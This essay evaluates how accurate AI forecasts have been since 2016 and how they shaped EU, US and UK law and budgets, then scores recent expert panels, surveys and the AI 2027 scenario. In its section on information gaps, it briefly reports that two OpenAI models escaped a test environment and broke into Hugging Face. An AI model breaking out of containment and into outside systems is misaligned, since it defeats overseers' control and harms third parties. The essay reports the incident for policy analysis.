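An annual review of the field run by investors has the best record of one-year predictions from the period. Each edition makes several predictions, and the next one grades them. For the predictions of 2018 to 2020, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 12 hits, 3 partial hits and 7 misses out of 22. That is 55% right, or 61% with half credit for the partial hits. These figures aren't really comparable with the 46% in the table of thirty claims, because nobody knows how hard either set was to predict. The investors say they choose unlikely events, but they give no probabilities.

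The predictions cover company deals and politics as well as technology. About ten concerned what the technology could do, such as playing the video game StarCraft, and of those, six were hits, two were partial hits and two were misses. One, made in 2019, the year Musk promised a million robotaxis, was that self-driving would remain mostly at the research stage. Its margin was generous, because it allowed any one company up to 15 million miles and the highest figure the investors found was 1.45 million.

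Some of the grades are too kind. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists every prediction with the reason for its verdict, and three of the hits look doubtful:

- In 2018 the investors predicted that a major institution would stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". They counted OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, but OpenAI had withheld the model for fear of misuse.
- They predicted "a significant research breakthrough" from a Chinese laboratory the same year, and accepted a contest win and a fast training run.
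- In 2020 they predicted the first model with 10 trillion parameters. They counted a Microsoft demonstration that it could train models of up to 32 trillion, which is not the same as producing a useful one.

If these three count as misses, the score falls to 9 out of 22, or 41%. Self-grading is therefore very useful as a public record but much less useful as a score. The investors keep their original wording and explain each verdict, so an outside reader can find the generous ones in an afternoon. Most of the commentators in the table never gave readers a record they could check this way.

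## How the assumptions shaped laws and budgets

The investors' wrong predictions about the coming year did their readers little harm. Bad forecasts by governments could do more damage, because governments wrote some of their assumptions about AI into laws and spending plans that lasted for years.

Harm can come from the forecast or from the rule built on it. If a treasury sets money aside for driverless cars expected in 2021 and they are late, it can usually spend the money later or on something else. A law with no category for a new kind of system is harder to fix, because legislators have to amend it.

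### Europe regulates by purpose

In 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, to advise it. The group's ethics guidelines of April 2019 supplied most of the requirements in the Commission's later AI law. The group also gave officials a common description of the technology in *A definition of AI* (2018), which classed all deployed AI as narrow and listed common-sense reasoning and self-awareness among the abilities that general AI would still need. The paper's running example was a machine that looks at a floor, decides whether it is dirty and cleans it. The paper gave a fair picture of AI in December 2018, two months before GPT-2 was announced.

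The European Commission's plans for regulating AI depended on each system having one purpose, known to its maker. The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 proposed two tests for a high-risk application. The application had to belong to a listed sector, such as healthcare or transport, and its use within that sector had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment-scheduling program would meet the first test but normally fail the second. Recruitment software, however, would count as high-risk in any sector.

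The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, from April 2021, replaced the two tests with a list of uses. AI would be high-risk if its provider intended it for a listed use, or if it served as a safety component in products such as machinery. The Commission called this framework "future-proof". It could add uses to the list, but only within areas that the law had already defined.

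Regulating by *intended purpose* works well for a program that sorts job applications. The maker knows that employers will use it to choose staff, so the maker can check the training data for bias and write suitable instructions. But an employer can also paste fifty CVs into a chatbot and ask for the best five. The company behind the chatbot didn't build it for recruitment and may never learn about this use, and the employer can't inspect the training data.

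In the EU's AI Act, legislators could classify a chatbot as high-risk because somebody might use it for recruitment, but then its provider would have to prepare for every high-risk use the Act listed. Or they could put all the duties on the employer, who can't fix the model. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared regulating general-purpose systems under the Act to fitting a square peg into a round hole. The European Commission had considered applying its requirements to all AI systems, whatever their risk, which would have covered language models but also spam filters. Officials chose a narrower option that kept costs down.

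This design had other reasons behind it besides the belief that AI was narrow. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* traces the idea to EU product safety law, which gave the drafters a familiar method. Most people who answered the Commission's consultation also favoured rules based on risk.

Still, the Commission published its proposal eleven months after OpenAI described GPT-3, and the proposal did not mention general-purpose AI. Lee and Chaudhry point out in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models* that few people outside the field had heard of it. But officials had been taking expert advice for more than two years, so that excuse is weaker for them.

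### Adding the general-purpose model

National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament then changed the text in stages:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No mention |
| November 2021 | Council draft | Supplying such a system does not by itself bring it under the law |
| December 2022 | Council's position | Duties if the system might end up in a high-risk use |
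| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on the underlying models |
| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties on general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful |

Governments had therefore noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT, but they first tried to solve it by leaving most general-purpose systems out. According to a 2023 negotiating paper from the Council of the EU, the Council later wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that could become part of high-risk ones, and to let the Commission adjust the requirements afterwards. Parliament wanted requirements for the models themselves.

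The final EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, keeps the list of purposes and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. *Recital 97* defines such a model by what it can do: it must show "significant generality" and perform many different tasks competently, however its provider puts it on the market. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them and have a copyright policy. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

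The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold is about 30 times the computation used to train GPT-3, half that used for GPT-4 and a fiftieth of that used for Grok 4.

This threshold uses computation as a guide to ability, as Brockman did before Congress in 2018. It is a rough guide, because scale explains only part of the progress in language models. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, including some far from the best. But the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and it can apply the rules to a model below the threshold. These rules therefore depend less on an accurate forecast than the 2021 list did.

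The duties on models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

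The EU has postponed the high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The rules that the proposal left out are already in force.

The omission seems to have done less harm than it could have, because the negotiators noticed it before they passed the law. Even if the 2021 proposal had included rules for models, those rules would have had to wait for the same negotiations. The main harm was probably that the rules for models were written in haste. The Commission had spent two years preparing its requirements for high-risk systems, while the negotiators went from Parliament's position on models to a final deal in six months.

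The assumption also affected staffing. In 2021 the Commission expected each member state to need between 1 and 25 full-time staff, who could build on existing arrangements for inspecting products. The Commission is now responsible for evaluating leading language models, which is a different job from inspecting products. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people.

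### The same policies either way

In 2016, the National Science and Technology Council considered how much a technology that might never arrive should affect policy. It concluded that worries about superintelligent AI should have little influence for the time being, because the right near-term policies were almost the same whether or not the worries were justified.

This argument is attractive because it spares officials a forecast that nobody can make well, and it was sound for research spending. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. The White House's economists thought that doubling or tripling research spending across all fields would benefit the country through faster economic growth, a case that did not depend on when human-level AI would arrive.

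The argument fails for policies that are expensive or intrusive and pay off only if powerful general systems appear. Suppose a government team able to test such systems costs $100 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage in any year when they arrived. The team is worth its cost only if the chance of their arrival is above 1% a year. If "very unlikely" within 20 years means 10%, the chance averages about 0.5% a year, and the government should wait. An official who raised the estimate to 2% a year after seeing GPT-3 should hire the team. These figures are invented, but they show that the right policy can change with the forecast.

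By 2023 governments had found that they lacked information about advanced AI models and staff who could test them. That October President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations and the results of their safety tests, because officials had no right to that information. The order lasted until January 2025. Britain set up an institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, which few people in government could do.

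The information problem remains. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

The Council has a reasonable defence. Its claim covered only the near to medium term, and in 2016 a testing team would have had little to test beyond programs that played games or labelled pictures. Rules written then would probably have suited those programs and needed rewriting later, as Europe's did. The Council also recommended research on long-term AI and how to manage it. MIRI, which was far more worried about superintelligence than the Council, called the report "very promising".

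President Obama defended waiting in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He thought it somewhat prudent to consider benchmarks that would show general intelligence was on the horizon. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, later generations could "figure it out". This plan is sensible as long as someone monitors those benchmarks.

### Recommendation 10

In Recommendation 10, the Council told its subcommittee on machine learning to monitor AI, update the list of milestones as expert opinion changed, and report regularly to senior officials. In Recommendation 12, the Council asked companies to tell the government if they were likely to reach a milestone soon. This request relied on the companies' goodwill, although the Council warned that competition could make laboratories more secretive. The warning was a good one, since OpenAI published the size of GPT-3 but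 not of GPT-4.

The Obama administration left office three months after the report came out. The subcommittee continued, and in May 2018 the Trump White House created a Select Committee on AI above it. But a federal progress report in November 2019 described what agencies had done with their research money and did not track how close AI had come to the milestones.

In a law enacted in January 2021, Congress gave a similar task to a new national advisory committee on AI, whose subjects included progress toward artificial general intelligence. The Commerce Department did not appoint the members until April 2022. The committee published its first annual report in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release.

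It is unclear whether the subcommittee ever briefed senior officials on the milestones. Recommendation 10 only asked it to "consider" reporting to the public, so it could have done the work in private. But Brockman was still advising governments in June 2018 to track AI progress themselves, so any such work was not very visible.

If nobody did the monitoring, the government missed a warning that was easy to get in mid-2020, when GPT-3 met the milestone for transfer learning. The EU's AI Office now does similar monitoring. In November 2026 it presented its advisory forum with a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

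### Britain's self-driving law

When Britain set its goal of driverless cars by 2021, it also promised to change the law, but this took much longer than ministers had hoped. Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads operating under the self-driving pilot scheme* (2026) describes the two main statutes. An Act of 2018 set up a list of self-driving vehicles and arrangements for insuring them. The Automated Vehicles Act, which became law on 20 May 2024, covers vehicle approval, the regulation of vehicles in use, incident investigation and permits for passenger services.

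Ministers had hoped that the 2024 Act would put driverless cars on the roads in 2026. Moran (2025), in *Driverless cars arrival on UK roads delayed until 2027*, reported that a new government had delayed this by a year while it prepared the detailed regulations. Less than three weeks later, the UK government (2025) brought small commercial pilots forward to spring 2026. The part of the Act on passenger permits came into force on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). The government expects the rest to follow from late 2027, about six years after the original goal.

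The mistaken date for driverless cars did little harm to the public finances. Pinsent Masons reported that the 2017 Budget mainly promised new testing rules for the cars and a prize for ideas about road design. Much larger sums went to things that did not depend on driverless cars, such as £200 million for charging electric cars.

The same Budget allocated £75 million to carrying out the recommendations of a review of the AI industry, and cited an estimate that AI could raise GDP by 10%, or roughly £200 billion a year, by 2030. Even if the estimate was a hundred times too high, the spending could still have been worthwhile if it helped bring about the benefit.

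The goal may also have done some good. Lawyers need years to decide who pays after a crash and who is to blame when nobody is driving, and they can do that work before the cars are ready. British ministers started early because they thought the cars were nearly ready. With a more accurate forecast, they might have put the work off.

Britain's target date had been too early, but by 2025 its law was late and was holding companies back. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in several American cities, while companies in Britain still could not run such a service. Waymo's cars might not have coped with London even if the law had allowed them.

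Anthony Foxx's US transportation department avoided tying its policy to a date for the arrival of driverless cars. In September 2016 it issued guidance for manufacturers and a model policy for the states, and planned to update both as evidence accumulated. Foxx expected driverless cars everywhere by 2021, but the guidance was useful whether or not that happened. The National Science and Technology Council also urged the department to improve how safety data was shared, because companies reported incidents inconsistently and had no common system for near misses. In June 2021 the federal road safety regulator began to require crash reports for automated cars. These reports would have been useful in 2016, when there were a few hundred test cars, and they matter more now that Waymo alone has more than 4,000 cars.

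## What the record says about the forecasts policy relies on now

Governments have many more AI forecasts to use than they had in 2016. Standing panels answer new questions every month, forecasting tournaments collect probability estimates, and research groups publish models of when AI will automate its own development. In the older record, software tended to arrive sooner than people expected, and machines in the physical world later. Enough forecast deadlines have passed since 2022 to check whether that pattern still holds.

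### Panels and tournaments since 2022

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament about threats to humanity, with 172 questions on subjects from nuclear weapons to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have come due. For AI, it gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
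|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, the answers to these four questions have average Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. The four misses aren't independent, since anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have made all of them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

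The same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In 2016, AI researchers had similarly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics and overestimated its progress in doing laundry. Open Philanthropy found that participants in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computation.

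Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament also failed to beat two simple forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend forecast.

The largest error was again in mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes surveys of AI researchers run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest, from December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of Millennium Prize rank, according to Todd. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that AI solved one in September 2026, which was less than two years after the survey.

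A newer panel had more evidence and still forecast badly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, which regularly questions 339 experts along with superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked them about the Millennium problems in August and September 2025, just after the Olympiad result. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Scored against the same event, those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Todd, a panel member, had said 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such progress, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

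In October 2026 Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, much like the general public, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He had himself predicted a top score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, which was well above the average forecast of any group on the panel. The top score was already 53% a year before that deadline. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

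Many of the forecasts in Todd's comparison were not due until December, so scoring them in October may make the forecasters look slower than scoring them in December would. The misses in mathematics and programming were far too large for this bias to explain.

A survey of 421 people avoids the problem, because all its questions came due at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

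| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately than the superforecasters had, but they were forecasting only a year ahead. They also expected unusually fast AI progress. Most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half the group expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

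Their benchmark forecasts don't justify equal trust in their date of 2030. Within the group, people who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-range questions also had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risk. A good record over one year is therefore weak evidence for a date 20 years away, whether the date is early or late.

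### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd found that company leaders were the main group that expected progress too soon, and they were only slightly early. His rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months. The record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), where only one of five settled predictions was correct. But that anonymous website tracks only 11 forecasts, chosen for being high-profile, and one of the misses is Hinton's old prediction about radiologists.

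The two verdicts are partly compatible. The site also counts as a miss the forecast by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code in 2025. Infobae reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's own code in September 2026, so Todd would call this a short delay, at least at Anthropic. An official who has to plan several years ahead should care more about the length of the delay than about whether the forecast missed its date. But Todd's rule comes from short-range promises, and nobody has shown that it works for ten-year ones. Delays can also be much longer, as with Elon Musk's million robotaxis, which were due in 2020 and are already six years late.

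Confident scepticism has continued to do badly too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% year on year in the first half of 2026. Luu also found Zitron's reasoning wrong, because it relied on problems too small to cause a collapse.

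The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In it, AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent, meaning far better than the best people at nearly everything, all during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they put the figure at about 75%. At a pace of 65%, an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months (20/0.65), and at 75%, after about 27.

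The predictions behind the single percentage varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted $18 billion in revenue for OpenAI, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. It also predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. The percentage also depends on the method of averaging. Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the predictions by category, but a simple average of all of them would have given 75%, and the median would have been 84%.

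The group was grading its own work, though in this case it chose the less flattering number and published the spreadsheet. The later improvement calls for more caution. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70 to 90%, but the group had by then dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so part of the increase may come from removing slow results.

Even a pace of 65% is a fairly good score for such a detailed scenario. But in February 2026 the group's central forecasts for full automation of programming were later than 2027, with Kokotajlo's median at 2029 and Lifland's in the early 2030s.

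### The economy and politics

Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. This was the easiest forecast to make, because GDP growth changes slowly and predicting no change is usually accurate on such questions, though it will miss any large change that does occur.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collected forecasts for the United States from economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5%, only slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. Economists expected this modest growth even though, on average, they put a 61% chance on at least moderate AI progress by 2030, which included robots that wash dishes as quickly as people and taxis that can drive anywhere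 a person can.

Karger and colleagues also asked about a rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Economists expected annual growth of 3.5% in that scenario, which would double the economy in about 20 years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. This would be a large change, but much smaller than some people in the industry expect. In 2025, Amodei suggested that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within five years, a forecast that has not yet been resolved.

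The experts disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon such AI would arrive. So even a treasury with a perfect forecast of AI capabilities might not know how much tax revenue to expect.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records on AI earned them largely by taking steep trend lines seriously, and that there is no trend line for political questions such as how voters will react to an accident or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Nardo's main example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents but wrongly predicted that the internet would split into ideological camps. *AI 2027* has the same weakness. In its scenario, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, but the Chinese companies still compete with each other.

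Two scenarios that share an author are weak evidence, but the survey of 421 people supports Nardo on public opinion, where the median forecast was more than three times too high. Revenue fits Nardo's view less well, because it is an economic outcome and even enthusiasts underestimated it by half. Companies can evidently earn a great deal from AI before it visibly affects national statistics.

A government can get forecasts on different subjects from different people. Superforecasters became known for forecasting geopolitics, so it would be reasonable to ask them about Taiwan even though they did poorly at predicting AI performance on mathematics benchmarks.

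### Dates from 2027 to 2116

Current forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ widely. The investors behind the State of AI Report ended their October 2026 predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that they did not define AGI, so nobody can say how they will grade the prediction. They scored their previous year's predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, or 45% if each partial hit counts as half.

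The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the LEAP panel's forecasts of when most of the panel will agree that a certain kind of AI system exists. The system must beat 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

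Those dates are easy to misread because they assume that it happens before 2100, and the median chance of that was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by that year, which reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The experts also put about 20% on 2039 or earlier, which may matter more to a defence or labour ministry than the median.

| Forecast | Event | Median date |
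|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026, as Lee reports | AI replaces the programmers at an AI company | 2028 |
| The 421 forecasters, start of 2025 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
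| LEAP experts, 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their date of 2047 was 13 years earlier than the date in a similar survey the year before. The 69-year gap between their answers to the two questions came from how the questions were worded, as did a similar gap in 2016.

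Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement, since the 421 forecasters and the 2,778 researchers dated the same event 17 years apart. RAND's April 2026 review of such forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions. It adds that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and treats this agreement as a stronger signal. That is reasonable up to a point, but the people behind all three methods follow the same news and read each other's work.

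Officials can't simply adjust new forecasts for past errors. Superforecasters used to underestimate the pace of AI progress, but on LEAP they now expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, while experts say 2030. An official who moved all the superforecasters' dates earlier might be correcting a mistake that superforecasters no longer make.

Some forecasts give policymakers no date for advances in AI. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, collects foreign-policy experts' descriptions of the world in 2035. The experts disagreed about almost everything except that governments were failing to keep up.

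### Five questions for a forecast

The scored forecasts, old and new, suggest what to ask before basing a policy on one:

- *Who first gave the date?* The Stanford panel's date for driverless cars came from a business website. If it comes from a company, the official should expect some delay, and should find out how late that company's earlier promises were.
- *What exactly has to happen?* Capability, deployment and adoption can be decades apart.
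- *How far ahead is it?* A forecaster's success with next year's benchmarks says little about 2045. For any horizon, a range with probabilities is more useful than a single year.
- *Why should it happen by then?* A measured trend or a specific obstacle gives other people something to check. "Experts believe" does not, and neither does a list of things AI gets wrong today.
- *What would show that the forecast was wrong, and when?* If the answer is "nothing before 2050", the forecaster should name something that ought to happen sooner.

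On 19 November 2026 Defense One, a news site covering American defence policy, published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). The full headline continues, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". According to the summary, this is because AI is speeding up research, "potentially creating a runaway loop". Busy officials often see only an article's headline and summary, so it is worth applying the questions to the claim as it appears there.

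The date comes from unnamed "experts". A defence official would want to know how many there are, whether they work for AI companies, and whether they reached their views independently. The admission of error is creditable, but it also shows that an expert's opinion can change a great deal.

"Superintelligent" describes a capability, but an armed force needs to know when an opponent could use it, which also depends on computing power, secure networks and commanders willing to rely on it. The forecast also needs a threshold for "superintelligent". Without one, someone could declare it correct because AI already surpasses nearly everyone at proving theorems.

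The claim can't be scored as worded. "As soon as next year" gives an earliest date but no latest one, and "may" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance, so the claim won't have been wrong if 2027 passes without superintelligence. The official should ask the experts for their probabilities of superintelligence by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035.

The reason is better than the wording, because people can measure part of it. In November 2026 METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought this was probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

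A doubled pace still doesn't establish that the loop will run away. Suppose AI now makes a year's worth of progress, at the old pace, in six months. What follows depends on whether each further step gets easier or harder:

| Time for each further year's worth of progress | Time for ten years' worth |
|---|---|
| 20% less than for the one before | About 27 months |
| Always six months | 5 years |
| 10% more than for the one before | About 8 years |

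All three cases fit the evidence that progress has doubled in speed, but only the first is a runaway loop. The claim of a runaway loop would look much weaker if METR found about the same pace at the end of 2027, and much stronger if the pace had doubled again by the summer.

The RAND review proposes similar warning signs, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

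These findings are not a reason for the official to ignore the headline. The review compares such forecasts to military contingencies, which planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely they are. Even a 5% chance of superintelligence in 2027 would be enough to justify better security at AI laboratories and a plan for who decides what in an emergency, but not enough to justify cancelling every weapons programme that finishes after 2027.

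### Where the old record is a poor guide

The forecasts of 2016 to 2020 do not test the runaway loop, in which AI speeds up its own development, because AI did very little AI research in those years. Human researchers, whose numbers grew fairly steadily, produced the trends in computing power and benchmark scores. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a pilot survey that asked eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters what would follow if such a loop began. The survey can show where informed people disagree, but it is far too small to settle who is right.

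In the older record, the evidence for doubting technologists' predicted dates also came mostly from cars and radiology, where a product had to deal with roads, hospitals and regulators. The same skepticism would have made a forecast of AI progress in mathematics in 2025 less accurate. It remains sensible for humanoid robots and for any claim about how quickly employers will change the way they work.

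Deliberate delay could also make current forecasts harder to grade than the earlier ones. Nobody in 2016 expected a government to stop AI from progressing, so a missed date usually meant that the technology was harder than people thought. The AI Futures Project now says its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a law or treaty slows the companies down, a missed date wouldn't necessarily mean the group was wrong about the technology, and a grader would have to estimate what would have happened without the slowdown.

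The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts two predictions of how long AI would take to match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver predicted 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system, so Cowen's prediction was closer than Silver's but not clearly right. Ministries will probably start to use these systems for their own planning, although none of the systems has yet had time to build a record on questions that take ten years to answer.
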